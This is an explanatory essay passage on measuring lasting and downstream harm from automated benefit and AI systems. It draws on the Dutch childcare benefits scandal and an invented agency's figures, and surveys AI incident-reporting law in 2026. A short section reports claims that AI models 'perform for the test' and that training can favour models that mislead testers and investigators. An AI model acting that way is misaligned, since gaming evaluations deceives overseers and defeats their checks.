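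An assessor could also have used the selection records to compare how often checks found faults among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the model sends 1,000 applicants from each group for checks, and staff find faults with 200 of the Dutch applicants and 100 of the non-Dutch applicants. The model is then selecting non-Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. This test can miss discrimination if staff search one group's papers more closely or treat a missing signature as a fault, so the assessor would have had to recheck some of the files without seeing the applicants' nationality.

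Debt records could have shown what happened to families after the tax authority demanded that they repay childcare benefit. Victims also owed money to the agencies that handle fines, student loans and unemployment benefit. More than 21,000 victims and partners had debts at CAK, a public body whose work includes collecting from people who have fallen behind on health insurance. CAK's staff could not have seen from its own files that a demand to repay childcare benefit had come first. CBS can link records from different public bodies, as it later did for child protection, and could have compared families' debts before and after a demand with those of similar families. But the comparison would have missed loans from relatives, and linking databases could not have recovered letters from parents that the tax authority had failed to register.

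Complaints and objections gave the earliest warning, though they came from only a few hundred families. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families who had used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, and criticised the tax authority's treatment of them as disproportionately harsh. Sandra Palmen, who now runs the redress operation, was then a lawyer at the authority. Five months before the report, she had reviewed the same case and advised the authority in an internal memo to compensate the parents, but it did not follow her advice.

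## Reporting the result and choosing when a count is enough

Sandra Palmen could see from the files on one childminding agency that the Dutch tax authority owed the Eindhoven parents compensation, and she didn't need severity weights to reach that conclusion. People who defend counting argue that most safety decisions are like this, because they start with a definite event that somebody can check.

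### The case for counting

Their favourite example is aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes to it in confidence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days.

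A single report from the United crew might have saved 92 lives. Investigators could have checked that report against the chart and the clearance, but nobody can check a severity weight that way, because it is partly a judgement about what matters.

An event also has a date, an operator and usually a product version, so someone can be held responsible for it. An estimate that chatbots account for 2% of depression doesn't show who is responsible. Counts are also available sooner. The invented benefits agency could see its 100 wrongly stopped payments within weeks, whereas evictions in the district might take nine months to appear. Two assessors who disagree about whether debt is worse than a lost vote can still agree that 100 payments were wrongly stopped.

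The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives similar reasons for making companies report serious incidents: early warning, clear accountability, quick correction and public trust. A defender of counting could add that a company can argue for years about the weights, durations and comparisons in a burden estimate, but can less easily dispute 100 letters of apology.

These are good reasons to keep counting, but they don't justify every use some readers make of counts. The aviation system warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is. It uses reports to find hazards and leaves measuring accident rates to others.

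### Decisions that need more

A count can rank two options correctly if the events are alike, last equally long and come from the same amount of use. The agency's current model wrongly stopped 100 payments, and last year's version would have wrongly stopped 30. Returning to last year's version is the right choice unless its mistakes last more than 3.3 times as long (100 ÷ 30). If nothing suggests they do, the agency can act without measuring the burden.

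This test doesn't work for harms of different kinds. To choose between preventing 100 stopped payments and preventing 400 leaked addresses, the agency has to judge how bad each harm is and how long it lasts.

Working out compensation takes even more detail. The 100 households lost £108,000 altogether, so equal shares would be £1,080 each. A household that missed one payment lost £400 and would get more than double its loss, while one that missed twelve lost £4,800 and would get less than a quarter of its loss. The finance department can use the total to decide how much to set aside, but it needs the dates in each file to know whom to pay.

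The expected number of failures can be the same whether ten hospitals share one model or each use a different one, so hospitals with a shared supplier need to know how many of them could fail together. Diffuse harm may produce no events to count. For example, the agency can find the eligible households that never applied only by comparing application rates with those in a similar district.

The table below gives the least elaborate measure that can answer each question:

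| Question | Measure | What a simpler measure would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fault come back since the repair? | Count | |
| How many people should the agency contact? | Count | |
| Is the new version safer per decision? | Rate | Changes in use |
| Has the system put people off applying? | Rate, compared with a similar place | People with no decision to appeal |
| Which of two different harms should come first? | Burden | Severity and duration |
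| How much money should the agency set aside for compensation? | Burden in pounds, from individual dates | Long losses |
| Do the same families lose out at several offices? | Overlap analysis | Several losses in one household |
| Would a second supplier prevent a joint failure? | Network model | Shared components and data |
| Where would wrong records spread next? | Network model | Links between offices |

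An assessor can start with the count and ask whether any plausible value for the missing information would change the decision. If so, the next step is to collect that information. The agency doesn't need a network model to decide how many letters to send, and a hospital worried about its only supplier can skip the severity weights until it knows whether a joint failure is possible.

### A report that readers can check

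A published result should let a stranger repeat the arithmetic and disagree with one assumption without throwing away the rest. Here is how the agency might fill in such a report, using figures from the earlier sections and one new invented comparison between groups:

| Part of the report | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Households in the agency's area, including those eligible but not claiming, for 24 months |
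| Comparison | Wrongly stopped payments: 100 with the current model, 30 with last year's version, 150 with checks by staff |
| Separate totals | 270 missed monthly payments (£108,000); 40 refusals of rent support; four lost homes; 120 to 180 households that did not apply |
| Distribution | Ten households missed 120 of the 270 payments. The error rate was 0.35% for lone parents (35 of 10,000) and 0.16% for others (65 of 40,000) |
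| Uncertainty | The range for missing applications depends on whether a neighbouring district is a fair comparison |
| Sensitivity to weights | Lost homes are the larger harm with officials' weights, and missed payments with claimants' weights |
| Sensitivity to links | 140 wrong decisions if the refusals led to no others; about 167 if each wrong decision led to 0.4 more |
| Cannot be estimated | Lower exam results, loans from relatives and extra visits to food banks |

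The separate totals come before any combined score because readers can't recover the totals from the score. The missed payments and lost homes come to 3.5 weighted years with the officials' weights and 5.8 with the claimants' weights. Someone who saw only the 3.5 couldn't tell whether it stood for four evictions or several hundred late payments, and couldn't try a different weight.

Each figure should also carry a label that gives its basis (direct records, partial sources or expert judgement) and the date staff collected the data. A later entry date can make old data look new, as it did in the INFORM index.

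If the agency reports that a harm "cannot be estimated", it should explain why and say what evidence would change that answer. Many readers would take the harm to be zero if the agency left the line blank or combined unknown and known harms in a single score.

### What an incident record would need

Most of these entries depend on information that staff must collect long after they have corrected the error. An ordinary incident record describes what went wrong and when. To measure lasting harm, it would also need fields like these:

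| Follow-up field | What staff record |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the loss | When the person lost the money or service, and when they got it back |
| Correction date | When staff corrected the original record |
| Dependent systems notified | Which offices or products received the output, when staff told them, and when each confirmed a correction |
| Later losses | What happened next, when, and the evidence that connects it to the first loss |
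| Household code | A coded identifier that offices can match without sharing names |
| Exposure | The model version and how many decisions it made in that period |
| Next check | A date, a named person and, eventually, the reason for ending the follow-up |

Suppose the agency corrects its own file after a month, but the housing office keeps using the old copy for another five months. With a single "resolved" date, the record would show a harm lasting one month. The additional fields would show that 40 households went without rent support for those five extra months, adding 200 household-months of harm.

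Staff should be able to record later losses as "none found", "not checked" or "not known", because an empty box could mean any of the three.

Companies will struggle to fill in such fields from memory. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. The Commission therefore considers it essential to keep records beforehand. The list of dependent systems is also much easier to keep from when the agency first shares its data than to reconstruct after a fault.

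### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

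The word "indirectly" covers some downstream harm. In one example from the draft guidance, a credit-scoring model wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses them a loan. The European Commission would treat the model as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it.

Other parts of the definition exclude much of the harm measured in earlier sections. Under the draft guidance, a breach of rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with rights "on a large scale", so 100 stopped payments in 50,000 decisions might not qualify unless they fell on a particular ethnic group. Disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible, so a faulty update that closed ten hospitals for two days might not count under that heading, although a resulting death would count under the first.

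For damage to property, the guidance includes "ripple effects" and people's livelihoods among the factors that help a company decide whether the damage is serious enough to report. These factors don't oblige the company to measure how far the effects went. The Act also has a category called widespread infringement, which covers harm to collective interests, such as public health, in several member states. This category comes closest to covering diffuse harm, but under the draft guidance it triggers a report only if the event is also a serious incident.

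"Systemic risk" is defined separately, for the most capable general-purpose models. It means a risk that comes from their capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, rights or society. This definition covers cascades and common-mode failures. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the resulting duties to assess and reduce such risks at EU level and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A developer can meet the first duty with a forecast, without measuring what happened to people downstream.

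Some of these rules did not yet apply in December 2026. In July, the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. An online copy of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting for those systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. These make more sense because a company cannot have a duty to report on high-risk systems before the classification applies.

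| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Companies that supply the systems |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025; Commission enforcement began in August 2026 | Model developers |
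| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet the duties on general-purpose models | Developers that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting starts in 2027 | Large developers of frontier models |

The deadline could be even later for a benefits model already in use. The amended Act gives suppliers and public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless someone significantly changes a system's design after the rules take effect.

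None of these rules requires anyone to add up downstream or cumulative harm, though the Code comes closest. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), its signatories must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause. They must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then give updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a company resolves an incident after one month, its final report is due by about the end of the third month, too early to include an eviction in the ninth.

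The American laws set a much higher threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A million separate losses of $2,000 would total more than $1 billion but would not come from a single incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as covering only security breaches, loss of control and harm on that scale, and as not requiring reports to be made public.

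The same paper notes that EU reports will go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. The AI Act and the Code require companies to monitor their products after release, but neither specifies how to analyse the data. That could change, because the Commission must publish guidance and a template for high-risk systems' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template would be a good place for correction dates and lists of dependent systems.

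### Proposals for independent measurement

Several proposals in 2026 tried to improve what governments learn about AI harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Its choices also matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

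Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover everyone who deploys a model as well as its developer. Once a company releases a model's weights, it may never see what other people's agents do with them. They also call for documentation of conflicts of interest and common standards for reports and the analysis that follows. They warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

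A proposal in Fortune (2026) would protect companies that monitor their systems in good faith and disclose incidents, much as the aviation system protects pilots. This would probably bring in more reports, but it can conflict with the need to follow up on lasting harm. NASA removes names and other identifying details from aviation reports, which makes people willing to report but prevents anyone from finding out later what happened to them. AI regulators could keep a confidential channel for near misses and a separate one that records the names of people who have suffered a loss. Companies protected for reporting an error could still have a duty to compensate those people.

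In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) go further and argue for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Verification would help establish facts such as how many payments stopped and for how long. An auditor could also confirm that a company had applied its chosen severity weights correctly, but not that the weights themselves were right.

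Reporting that starts only after a product's release would still miss some events. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the cyberattacks by AI models in the summer of 2026 happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems covers only products on the EU market. For general-purpose models, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had approached OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

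### Who could shrink the result

An organisation that measures its own harm can make the total smaller without falsifying a single record. The choices below would all be open to the benefits agency, and somebody could defend each one:

| Choice | Who might prefer it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one month | The agency | Lost payments fall from £108,000 to £40,000 |
| Leave out other offices | The agency or its supplier | The 40 refusals of rent support disappear |
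| Leave out people who never applied | The agency | Between 120 and 180 households disappear |
| Compare only with staff | The supplier | Wrongly stopped payments go from 100 to −50 |
| Compare only with no checks, and ignore fraud | A campaign against the model | The harm stays at 100 and the benefit of checking disappears |

Fixing the boundary and the comparison before anyone sees the results removes some of the temptation, but the agency may already know which offices copy its files. It would be safer for a regulator to set a minimum boundary for each type of system, after asking the people affected. A standard boundary would also make products easier to compare, but it could leave out a product's unusual harms. Assessors should therefore be free to add to the minimum but not to cut it.

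Penalties can make the problem worse. If a fine rises with the measured burden, every later loss the agency finds will cost it money, which gives it a reason to stop looking. A fixed penalty for failing to follow people up would avoid this.

Counts and test scores can be gamed too. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that oversight based on benchmarks misses how models "perform for the test". Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can favour models that mislead testers and investigators, and that no method yet reliably prevents this. Rent arrears and court records are harder to manipulate this way, because landlords and courts keep them for other purposes and the model has no part in producing them.

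### Who would pay for the follow-up

Following people for two years costs money, though not always much. If an interview costs £50 and the agency interviews each of the 100 households three times, the total is £15,000, about 14% of what the households lost in payments.

If an error affected 10,000 households, interviewing them all would cost £1.5 million. Interviewing a random sample of 200 would cost £30,000. If four of the 200 had lost their homes, the best estimate would be 200 lost homes among the 10,000 households, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 500. That range is precise enough to show that the error had serious consequences, but not to set a compensation budget. The agency could then spend more on checking court records for the other households.

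At present, whoever happens to investigate would pay much of the cost. The housing office would have to check its copies of the agency's files, and a charity might interview the families. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement from a company under its authority, but only if the company has not complied, so a company that followed every rule and still caused lasting harm would owe nothing for the follow-up.

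A small levy on use would cover such cases. The agency's model made 50,000 decisions in the month of the fault, so 30p a decision would have raised the £15,000. Since most months would have fewer errors, the regular levy could be lower. The money should go to a body that chooses its own interviewers, because an agency that hires them directly could also decide when the interviews end.
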